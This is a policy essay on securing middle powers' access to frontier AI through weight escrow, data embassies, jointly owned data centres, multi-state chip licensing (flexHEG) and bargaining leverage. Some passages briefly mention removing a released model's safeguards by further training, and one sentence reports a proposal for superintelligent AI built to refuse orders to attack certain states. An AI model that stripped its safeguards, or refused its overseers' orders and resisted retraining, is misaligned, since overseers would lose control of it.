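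A model that is slightly behind on a general index can be much further behind on a particular task. Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026, about 5 points below Fable 5. That month the British and American government testing institutes asked it to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, running a program of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times on average. The comparison somewhat overstates what ordinary customers could do with the closed models, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Still, a gap of this size could badly hurt a state that relies on AI to find flaws before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much other defensive work, such as sorting security logs and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier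 model.

Updating the escrowed copy often would help only until the cut-off. After that, the recipient would receive no more updates or repairs. Its engineers could fix flaws in the surrounding software if the deposit included the source code. But if the provider discovered a new way round the model's safeguards and retrained its own versions to block it, nobody would have to tell the recipient.

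### Theft and misuse

A deposit gives thieves another target, and a provider might refuse to take part for that reason alone. But an encrypted file whose key is divided among nine holders is probably harder to steal than the provider's working copies, which it has to decrypt to serve customers. The riskiest time is the test before encryption, when the weights are briefly readable outside the provider's buildings. Monthly refreshes would create twelve such occasions a year instead of two. After a release, the recipient would also have working copies and might guard them less well than the provider did.

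Misuse after release is a more serious objection, because the provider could no longer see what people did with the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect this because the attackers were using its own service. If the same group ran a released copy on its own machines, no provider would be watching, and the group could remove the model's safeguards with further training.

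The provider could deposit a less dangerous model, though Fable 5 would be a doubtful choice because skilled engineers with the weights might remove its block on cybersecurity tasks. A model that never had the dangerous abilities would be safer to deposit, but it would be of little use to a recipient that wanted escrow mainly to protect its cyber defences.

### What could the provider state do to stop it?

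The deposit would involve sending weights abroad, so the provider state could forbid it. But a state that wants the recipient's restraint has a reason to license the deposit when the agreement begins, and it can't easily undo the export later.

But every refresh is a new export, so a provider state could permit the first deposit, refuse later ones and let the model become obsolete without ever announcing a cut-off. The agreement should therefore license future refreshes in advance and make a missed refresh a reason to release the last deposit, so that the recipient gets it while it is still fairly new.

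The provider state could also post a bond like the one Patell and Guest describe, losing some of the money each time it blocked a refresh. They warn that a state can behave well until it gets its money back and then break its promise, so the agent would need to hold the bond for as long as the recipient relied on the escrowed copy. They also doubt that any politically acceptable sum would deter a government that expected enormous gains from powerful AI.

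The provider state might also claim that releasing the key is an export. American regulations already require permission to pass on a decryption key if the sender knows this would release technology that needs a licence. If the United States placed export controls on the weights, anyone holding the key who was subject to American law would risk prosecution for releasing it as the agreement required. Any licence to deposit the weights would need to cover release of the key as well.

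Microsoft points out that the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to stored data in criminal investigations, applies even to foreign companies with minimal contacts with the US economy. The Act doesn't deal with escrow, but a European bank or technology company that held a key would have similar contacts. The US government could threaten it with sanctions, so a Swiss address alone would give little protection.

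Patell and Guest raise the possibility that a powerful state would take its deposit back by force. Seizing one copy of the weights would achieve little if the recipient had another, so the provider state would have to target the key holders. With a threshold of three, it would need to stop seven of the nine holders. The recipient could hold one share itself and insist that several others go to public bodies in countries that do little business with the provider state.

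## Could computing centres under shared control guarantee access?

A recipient that gets a model out of escrow still needs machines to run it on. If a foreign company controls those machines, the company or its government can shut them down the day the recipient receives the key.

Four main arrangements can give the recipient more control. A foreign company can build a data centre on the recipient's soil. The recipient can keep machines abroad in a *data embassy*, a site that the host country has agreed not to enter or search. Several states can own a centre together. A chipmaker can build chips that run only when several states approve, wherever the chips are. In the table, "keys" means the passwords and cryptographic keys that control who can use the machines and read what is on them.

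| Arrangement | Who holds the building | Who holds the keys | Who has the spare parts | Who has legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned centre at home | The foreign company | The foreign company | The company and its chip supplier | The recipient over the site, the provider state over the company and the chips |
| Data embassy | Usually the host state or a local company | The recipient | Chipmakers, often in a third country | The recipient over the data, the host over everything outside the door |
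| Centre owned by several states | The owners, on one member's soil | Whoever the owners appoint | Chipmakers, perhaps in a member state | The host state, within the limits of the founding treaty |
| Chips needing several approvals | Anyone | The approving states for licences, the user for data | The maker of the sealed units | The approving states and the state where the chips are |

### Machines at home, abroad and in common

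The operator of a foreign-owned centre can lock out the local staff remotely. If the recipient country then sends in the police, it may gain control of the building and its power connection but be unable to start the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that export rules could require chips to wipe their memory, or even the data they need to start up, to guard against seizure by an untrusted government.

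The recipient gains some leverage from having the machines on its territory. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 200,000 chips planned for American-operated centres in Qatar would be worth over $6 billion, and their owners would probably lobby against any order that put the chips at risk. But the owners would have to obey such an order, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and a government that seized the chips would be unlikely to receive more.

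Estonia has the best-known data embassy. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of important state records on servers in Luxembourg so that its government can carry on if an attack disables the country's own systems. The Luxembourg authorities may not enter the site without Estonia's permission. A state with model weights but too little electricity at home could run them at a similar site. However, legal immunity of this kind mainly obliges the host not to interfere. Unless the agreement also covers electricity and internet connections, the host could cut off both without entering the building. American export rules would still apply to the chips inside.

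Immunity could even make a recipient less secure. If an American company's data centre in the recipient's country had the status of an embassy, the recipient would lose the right to enter it, and so lose the leverage it gets from having the machines on its soil.

States already share some large computers. The EU's supercomputing body paid about half the cost of LUMI, a machine in Finland, and a group of European countries paid the rest. Each country in the group distributes a share of the computing time based on its contribution. This works well among friendly countries that use the machine for research. But LUMI's processors come from the American company AMD, so the US government could make it hard to repair or replace them.

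### Chips that run only with several states' approval

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple designed the chip-based arrangement in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Their system, flexHEG for short, would work as follows:

1. The maker seals the AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data going in or out passes through this *guarantee processor*.
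2. The maker stores a list of approving states in the guarantee processor, with a public key for each. A state signs messages with a matching private key that it keeps secret, and the processor uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine.
3. When someone installs new rules, the processor counts the valid signatures from different states on its list. It accepts the rules only if there are enough, for example three out of five. New rules can also change the list or the number required.
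4. The rules, or a licence to operate, expire after a set time, such as three months. If nobody has renewed them by then, the chip stops or falls back to a restricted mode.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Nobody can trigger this circuit remotely.

The expiry date works as an off switch, because a chip stops when its licence runs out and its owner cannot forge a new one. A message telling the chip to stop would be less reliable, since the owner could block it. A new licence can be delivered by any route, even on a memory stick, so a high-security data centre doesn't need an internet connection.

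The most useful feature for a recipient is that a provider could encrypt a model to run only on particular sealed chips. The recipient could then use the model privately on its own chips, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would largely address the worry that a recipient might misuse a model released from escrow. The designers call this arrangement "irrevocable private black box access", but it is irrevocable only if the chips can keep running without the provider state's signature. If they need a new licence from Washington every three months, access is guaranteed for only three months at a time.

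Most of this existed only as a design in April 2025, when *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reviewed the hardware. One prototype checked what a chip was doing by measuring its power use. Nvidia had released an early system for encrypted computing that could also give evidence of what software a machine had loaded. It worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four security devices in enclosures with the top rating under an American standard. Nobody had publicly broken into these, but it was unclear whether they would keep out a state's engineers. Someone would also have to adapt the enclosures to AI chips, which give off a lot of heat.

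Petrie and Aarne thought that an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version. Manufacturers would take one to four years to build the system into chips, and the new chips would then take about three or four more years to displace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced the older ones between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding the parts to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could detach them more easily.

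Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests putting two guarantee processors in each unit, one from each bloc, and stopping the unit if they disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either could stop the unit by supplying a faulty processor. A recipient afraid of being cut off would do better with another option that Petrie and Aarne describe, in which three processors vote, so one faulty processor can't stop the unit.

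### Should one state be able to stop the chips, or to keep them running?

Suppose five states issue the licences, which last three months, and each state has a 1 percent chance of refusing at each renewal. There are 40 renewals in ten years. The table compares three rules, assuming the states decide independently.

| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Who can stop them | Chance of at least one stoppage in ten years | States that can together license a forbidden use |
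|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Any one state | 87% | All five |
| Any three | Any three states together | 0.04% | Any three |
| Any one | Only all five together | Almost zero | Any one |

If every state must sign, the chips will probably stop at some point even if the partners are very reliable. With a 1% chance of a missing signature at each of 200 separate decisions, the chance of at least one is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If one signature is enough and the recipient has a key, nobody can stop its chips by withholding a licence. But the recipient could then also license itself to train a forbidden model, so the provider state would give access without getting any restraint in return.

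States would often act together, so a provider state and two close allies holding three of the five keys could stop the chips under the three-signature rule whenever they agreed. Under the one-signature rule, a recipient without a key needs only one friendly keyholder. If the United States and China each held a key, a country cut off by one could turn to the other, though it might have to give something in return. The provider state would dislike this rule because a state that broke the agreement could do the same.

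An agreement can avoid much of the conflict by requiring different numbers of signatures for different actions. In the basic version of flexHEG for international use, all the approving states must sign a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the current ones. If the states quarrel, the old rules stay in force and the chips keep running. An access agreement could go further and let the recipient's chips run approved models indefinitely without a licence, but require every state's signature for a large training run. This would closely fit the bargain of access for restraint, because it would protect the use of existing models and restrict only the development of new ones.

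The drawback is that no state could revoke a permanent permission to run a model on the chips, even if researchers later found that the model could help someone build a weapon. Nobody could force users to install repairs to the permanent rules either, so an early programming mistake might last as long as the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes such rules as very hard to build into early versions.

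Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping some of its own data centres on the old ones. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if only three states approve extensions, two of them can refuse one and make demands of the third.

### Can a chip make anyone supply something?

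Hardware is much better at enforcing the recipient's obligations than the provider's. A chip can prevent a forbidden use by not running it. But supply depends on people doing things such as training a new model, making a replacement chip or sending an engineer, and a chip in the recipient's data centre cannot force them to do so.

Some parts of a promise to supply could still be automated. Sealed chips could keep running a model that the recipient has already received. They could also record which other chips had received a model, so that a provider could prove it had sent the same version to every member. A fixed-term licence could renew automatically unless enough states objected, which would at least spare the recipient having to ask.

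Access to new models is harder to guarantee. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a rule under which the provider's chips would block the deployment of a new model until the other members had received it. A trusted third party, like an escrow agent, would need to confirm the delivery, and the provider would have to train the model on chips that enforced the rule. Even then, the provider could delay a model for everyone or decide not to train it. According to the paper, states would more likely expect each other to share new models and enforce this by other means, perhaps with payment at a market price.

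Members could also use a power to block as a threat. If each bloc could refuse licences for much of the others' computing power, a provider that stopped supplying new models would risk losing the use of its own chips. The designers do not expect states to use this veto often, but they think it would help countries that are behind to bargain for technology or for a slower pace. However, the provider state would have to let foreign governments switch off much of its own AI industry, and the United States seems unlikely to agree to that while it leads. A state that secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips could also refuse to renew everyone else's licences.

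Automation cannot guarantee the supply of chips, repairs or staff. A contract could trigger a payment if they did not arrive, but the recipient would still lack them.

### Who would belong, and who would get the computing power?

The published plans for shared or allied control differ in who would decide on access. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only certified states could import advanced chips. He thinks the agreement would need just five active participants: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the supply chain. He expects the certifying agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China. A recipient outside the five would therefore depend on these friendly governments, and would have few other suppliers if they acted together.

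Belfield's agreement could later require chips that start a frontier training run only after all the parties approve it, which he compares to distributing a veto. A veto over training would support restraint without letting one member stop another's everyday use of AI.

He also discusses an allied training partnership whose members would pool money and computing power. Besides the United States, members could include the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with the big American technology companies and key chip suppliers such as TSMC. His closest model is the American-led F-35 fighter jet programme, which has three tiers of partners that reflect how much each one pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets its aircraft.

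The F-35 is also a warning about such partnerships. Although Turkey was a partner and made parts for the jet, the United States, the leading member, expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system that it considered a threat to the aircraft's secrets. Turkey had not broken any rule against cutting off the other partners.

A fixed share of the machines probably protects a small contributor better than a place in a queue. The leading state can rearrange a queue when chips run short, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Japan's fuel contracts in 1974. A contributor with a fixed share at least knows which machines it is entitled to use.

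Scher and colleagues would give the fewest states a say, because they want to keep their American and Chinese Executive Council small enough to change the agreement quickly. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. A national AI service would need far more computing power than that, so both superpowers would know where each member's main machines were. That would make violations easier to find, but it would also make the machines easier for either superpower to disable.

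FlexHEG's designers expect the approving states to be major powers or blocs, because a powerful state would probably refuse to join if others could outvote it. Smaller states could share one vote. This might protect them against a rule that hurt all of them, but if only one of them were in a dispute with the United States, it would still have to persuade the others to use the group's veto.

### Could the host seize the centre?

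When several states own a computing centre, the country that hosts it can seize it before any court can act. Suppose five states own 100,000 chips in equal shares. If all the chips are in one of those states, its government can send in the army and take the 80,000 that belong to the others. This may be illegal under the treaty between them, but the other owners would be without their chips while they disputed the seizure.

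The owners could spread the chips out instead. Each of the five members could host 20,000 chips and own 4,000 of the chips at every site. A host that seized its site would gain 16,000 chips, but the other four countries could retaliate by keeping the 16,000 it owned there. Five sites would cost more than one and would be worse for a huge training run, which works best with its chips close together. They would still be suitable for running finished models.

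Chips that need licences to run could make seizure even less attractive if each owner licenses only its own chips. Stolen chips would then stop working when their current licences expired, and opening them to get round this would erase their keys. The host could still shut the others out by cutting the electricity, but it would gain no lasting computing power. This protection fails if any single member can sign a licence for any chip, because the host could then license the stolen chips itself.

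None of this protects the owners if the chipmaker's government stops the supply of new chips. Belfield says advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. Old chips can run finished models for longer, but some will break. If 5 percent failed each year, about 77 percent would be left after five years (0.95^5), while demand for AI would probably have grown.

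Sealed chips could make repairs harder. An ordinary technician who opened an enclosure to change a part might trigger the circuit that erases the keys, so the owners might need the original maker to service or replace the whole unit. Some enclosures also need a battery to keep their sensors working. The owners should therefore hold spare sealed units, with licences already arranged, before they rely on the centre.

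The owners of a shared centre would be in a stronger position if one of them made something the chipmaker's country needed. No state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises the possibility of deliberately keeping it that way. If the Netherlands were an owner, it could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips if the United States withheld the chips. Most groups of recipients have no member like that, and the Dutch government would have to risk its relations with Washington to protect its partners' computing power.

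## What can recipient states do if they do not trust the promise?

A state that doubts a promise of access can try to need the provider less, or it can acquire the means to make a cut-off damaging for the provider. For example, it could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, cut the power to American data centres on its soil, or sell its chip technology to China. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, recommends that the EU do both. The two aims partly conflict, because a country that runs its hospitals on American models is a more valuable customer but is also more vulnerable to a cut-off.

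### Can a recipient make a cut-off too expensive?

Forethought suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, use AI widely, buy shares in the companies once they are listed, and support American foreign policy. It also suggests that they build a relationship with China, so that they could credibly threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States refused them access. Forethought admits that few politicians would consider this threat today.

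*Cut Off*, by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the data-centre bargain in more detail. The host country offers an American company cheap or guaranteed electricity in return for a contractual promise always to supply frontier models. If the company breaks its promise, the host turns off the power and the company's chips sit idle. If the US government orders the cut-off, the company has a reason to lobby against it.

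A host country can offer an AI company something valuable if it builds data centres quickly. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost grows in proportion to size, a country that got a one-gigawatt centre running a year sooner would save its owner over $5 billion. Leicht told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that 18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark for a big data centre. He thinks a country that could match it could ask for *access parity*, meaning the same models that the company sells in America.

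But the company would bear most of the loss from a power cut, while the US government would decide whether to cut off access. In an earlier example, the relationship's future was worth 18 to the provider state, and a crisis raised the gain from breaking the promise to 30. Suppose the host can inflict a loss of *L* on the company, and the government gives that loss a weight of *w*. The promise survives the crisis if

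18 + *wL* ≥ 30.

A government that cared about the company's losses as much as its own would be deterred by a loss of 12. If it cared a quarter as much about the company's losses, the host would need to inflict a loss of 48.

Leverage deters officials only if they think about the recipient before they act. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration did not seriously consider the effect on allies when it issued the June order. Leverage may still help a recipient get access restored after a cutoff.

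Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the June order was a "red herring" for his proposal, because Americans lost Fable too, so parity held. He wants parity mainly as insurance against Washington favouring American businesses when there is no serious security concern. This aim is reasonable, but it leaves out security scares, when a recipient most needs protection. For restricted models such as Mythos, he expects the United States to demand security standards and limits on ties to China, and thinks hosting data centres would help only a little. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also says there is only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and cyber defence.

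No country seems to have tested the full bargain. Leicht said in June 2026 that none of the existing data-centre deals guaranteed access to frontier models. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get permission to import chips at all. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled in December 2025 after Washington brought food standards into the talks. OpenAI later backed away from its planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with companies to deals with the US government, which can link AI to any other dispute.

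### Do the other assets deter, or do they become hostages?

Forethought argues that wide adoption raises the cost of a cut-off to AI companies. Leicht's *Cut Off* gives a reason to doubt this. A software company can serve another customer at almost no cost, but every query to an AI model uses computing power, which the leading companies are short of. A company that loses a small country can therefore sell the same capacity to someone else, while the country can't replace the company's services as easily. Losing a small country could matter more to the company if chips became plentiful, and losing a market as large as the EU would matter even if they stayed scarce.

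Buying shares in an AI company looks like an even weaker safeguard. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $900 billion would cost $45 billion. The recipient would lose money if a cut-off lowered the share price, and the US government could freeze the shares. The investment would help mainly if the company guaranteed access in return, but export law could override that guarantee.

The Dutch company ASML has no competitor for its most advanced chipmaking machines, but guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that the company has given the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and has attracted more American pressure. The United States can retaliate through defence, finance and trade, where the Netherlands is much weaker. The post proposes that middle powers pool their assets, combining ASML with South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian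 and Norwegian energy. A group could withstand more retaliation than one country, as long as Washington didn't win over its members one at a time.

| Asset | What the provider side loses | What the recipient loses by using it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted data centre | The company's use of its chips | Investment, and any local services that run there | Deters the company, and the government only indirectly |
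| Wide use of AI | Sales, which it may replace | Its own public services | Mostly a hostage, except in a very large market |
| Shares | Perhaps some share value | Part of its own investment | Mostly a hostage |
| Chipmaking equipment | Future chip production | Export earnings, and more through American retaliation | Could deter if several countries act together |
| A turn to China | An ally and its technology | American markets and defence support | Deters only if the recipient could bear the cost |

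Forethought's most extreme proposal is that allies demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access at a later stage, when it might no longer need them. The threat would be hard to believe, because carrying it out could start a war with a nuclear power. Forethought also suggests that middle powers press for superintelligent AI designed to refuse orders to attack them. That would bind the United States only if it could not retrain or replace the AI, and Forethought concedes that Americans might find handing over to such an AI insane.

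### Using several suppliers

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three risks that need different remedies. A supplier may raise its prices, which the customer can resist by building software that works with several models. A supplier may ration its service when chips run short, so it helps to buy computing power from data centres in several places. A supplier may also cut the customer off altogether, and for this risk Leicht recommends secure national data centres for the most sensitive work and a somewhat weaker model from a trusted ally as a fallback.

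He doesn't think a country can remove all the risk. A country that ran its whole economy on its own models and machines would pay wartime costs in peacetime. This is a good argument against replacing everything, but it could still pay for a small reserve, as it does for oil or medicines.

Japan has taken a mixed approach. It relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing power and frontier models, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank, and invests in Japanese-language models for government use, according to Chatham House. Chatham House advises countries that want this flexibility to set aside emergency funds and negotiate with backup suppliers in advance. It warns that the approach requires expert staff, and that buying from both American and Chinese companies may make both governments suspicious.

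### What does a Chinese open-weight model change?

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after a cut-off. But the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, and the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed a larger gap in cybersecurity. According to ORF Middle East, American government evaluators put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and tests.

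For much ordinary work, a lag of several months hardly matters. DeepSeek V4 cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. ORF Middle East also reports that Chinese models handled over 45 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, up from under 2 percent in October 2024. OpenRouter sends queries to many companies' models, and its customers may not be typical, but many evidently found the Chinese models good enough.

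A state that switches to a Chinese model still depends partly on a foreign supplier. It needs someone to publish the next version, and the Chinese government could stop that. In April 2026 that government ordered Meta to reverse its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, which suggests that moving abroad doesn't free a company from Chinese control. Users also can't see the training data or rule out hidden flaws. ORF Middle East expects American agencies to scrutinise companies that rely heavily on Chinese models, much as they did with customers of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

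Open-weight models could fall further behind the frontier during a long cut-off, when a country would need them most. Some developers keep up through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger ones. This would be harder if the United States let only a few customers use the newest frontier models. A four-month lag measured while access is fairly open may therefore underestimate the lag after a long cut-off.

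### Sovereign clouds and the European Union

A *sovereign cloud* is a cloud service designed to limit foreign control over its data and operation. The European Commission proposed common rules for such services in its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026), the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the share of European providers has fallen to 13 percent. The European share was about 29 percent in 2017, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

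The proposal sets four levels of protection for public bodies. The shares below are what the Commission expects. The description of the fourth level comes from Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data centres in Europe | 70% |
| 2 | No remote shutdown by a state outside the EU | 20% |
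| 3 | EU ownership and control, with staff who are EU citizens | 9% |
| 4 | Control of the full supply chain, with no foreign interference | About 1% |

About 70 percent of government data would therefore be at a level that requires a European location but does not rule out a foreign shutdown. That level may be sensible for public websites and routine records, since stronger protection costs more, but it would be a mistake for anything a government can't do without for a few weeks. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, conclude that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up a European alternative.

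The top level will also be hard to reach. The EU makes less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for advanced chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). A cloud with European owners and staff would still need foreign chips to expand.

The law was still going through the European Parliament in early December. The two members leading the work presented a draft report on 11 November. They warned that suppliers could shop around for the most lenient label, and called for accredited auditors and common standards (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026). They also want critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and health to be assessed for the higher levels (techUK, *European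 Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*). Some companies, mostly from outside the EU, consider the Commission's proposal discriminatory (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026).

The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In July 2026 it opened a competition to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres, aiming to raise €20 billion of public and private money. The Commission had announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as sites for frontier models, but its priorities have shifted. On 16 September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, and emphasised specialised models for industry. Europe may well earn more this way, but it will keep importing the most capable general models.

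### Smaller moves by courts and governments

Some institutions have changed suppliers for particular tasks. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. In April 2026 the European Commission chose four groups of mainly European companies to provide its own cloud services, according to Digital Magazin. It is much easier for a court to replace its office software than for a bank to replace the newest AI model for finding security flaws.

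India has supported a national model through its IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. In April 2025 the government chose the company Sarvam to build a model with public computing power. No foreign provider can withdraw this model, but the programme uses Nvidia chips. India has also tried to reduce the damage that foreign models could do. According to ORF Middle East, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called an emergency meeting about Mythos with the central bank and the national cyber-response agency in April 2026, and told banks to share information about threats.

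Canada's November 2025 budget set aside C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing. In 2025, the British government announced up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. Together with India's budget, these commitments total less than $3 billion. They can pay for useful research, local services and an emergency fallback, but not for a competitor to the leading American companies.

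### Could several countries build a frontier model together?

In *Access is Not Safety*, the Swedish researchers Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies form a multinational partnership to pool money, researchers, data, energy and computing power. Otherwise, they argue, a country such as Sweden has to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind economically and militarily. The partnership could begin with a few countries and expand once its institutions worked. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and engineers, while others brought more chips or specialised data.

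Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's own models and a say in how it trained and controlled them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think this say matters because even a customer with perfect access to an American model has no influence over its training. They acknowledge that a partnership of states would not automatically be safer than a company.

They also admit that Europe has, by their figures, about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and that on current plans a large gap will remain through 2030. An earlier paper, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), put the United States' share of the world total at 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent, or a fifteenth of the American level.

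The proposal relies partly on *distributed training*, in which data centres in different places work on the same training run. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that no single European site can supply enough electricity for a frontier run, so distributed training could remove a serious obstacle. But it only combines chips Europe already has, and nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising techniques at the scale of the largest models.

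Leicht's *The Moonshot* estimates the cost of such a project at about $500 billion over four years. He calls the figures rough guesses.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Compensation and benefits to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Temporary computing power | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
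| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI systems that write code | 3 |

The gigafactory programme would raise roughly a twentieth of the total. The EU, Canada and Australia could probably borrow the rest, but their finance ministers would have to commit the money before anyone knew whether the model would work. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because each may expect to get better terms from Washington on its own. He wants members to pay most of their contribution at the start, with no right to take it back, to make it harder for the United States to lure them away.

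The project would at first depend on the country it was meant to protect against, because it would need Nvidia's chips and, for the first year or so, American coding systems. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment and materials if the US government blocks the chip sales. The threat would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the sales. He thinks American officials might allow the sales anyway, because they would not expect the project to succeed.

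Leicht rejects a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that allies can buy the best American models as long as the United States keeps offering them, and that second best won't be enough if it stops. This seems too strict. A weaker model could have kept many services running during the 19 days without Fable, and would reduce the loss *S* that makes a recipient easy to pressure. Earlier in 2026 Leicht himself suggested keeping the French company Mistral as a joint European fallback. Such a company needs steady customers, which is one reason Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from one another.

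The post by guywj suggests a cheaper first step, in which the coalition bargains for access with its pooled assets and builds a model only if that fails. Both plans need the same allies to stay together under American pressure, and bargaining first would show whether they could before anyone spent $500 billion. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, as chips became harder to buy and American companies moved further ahead.
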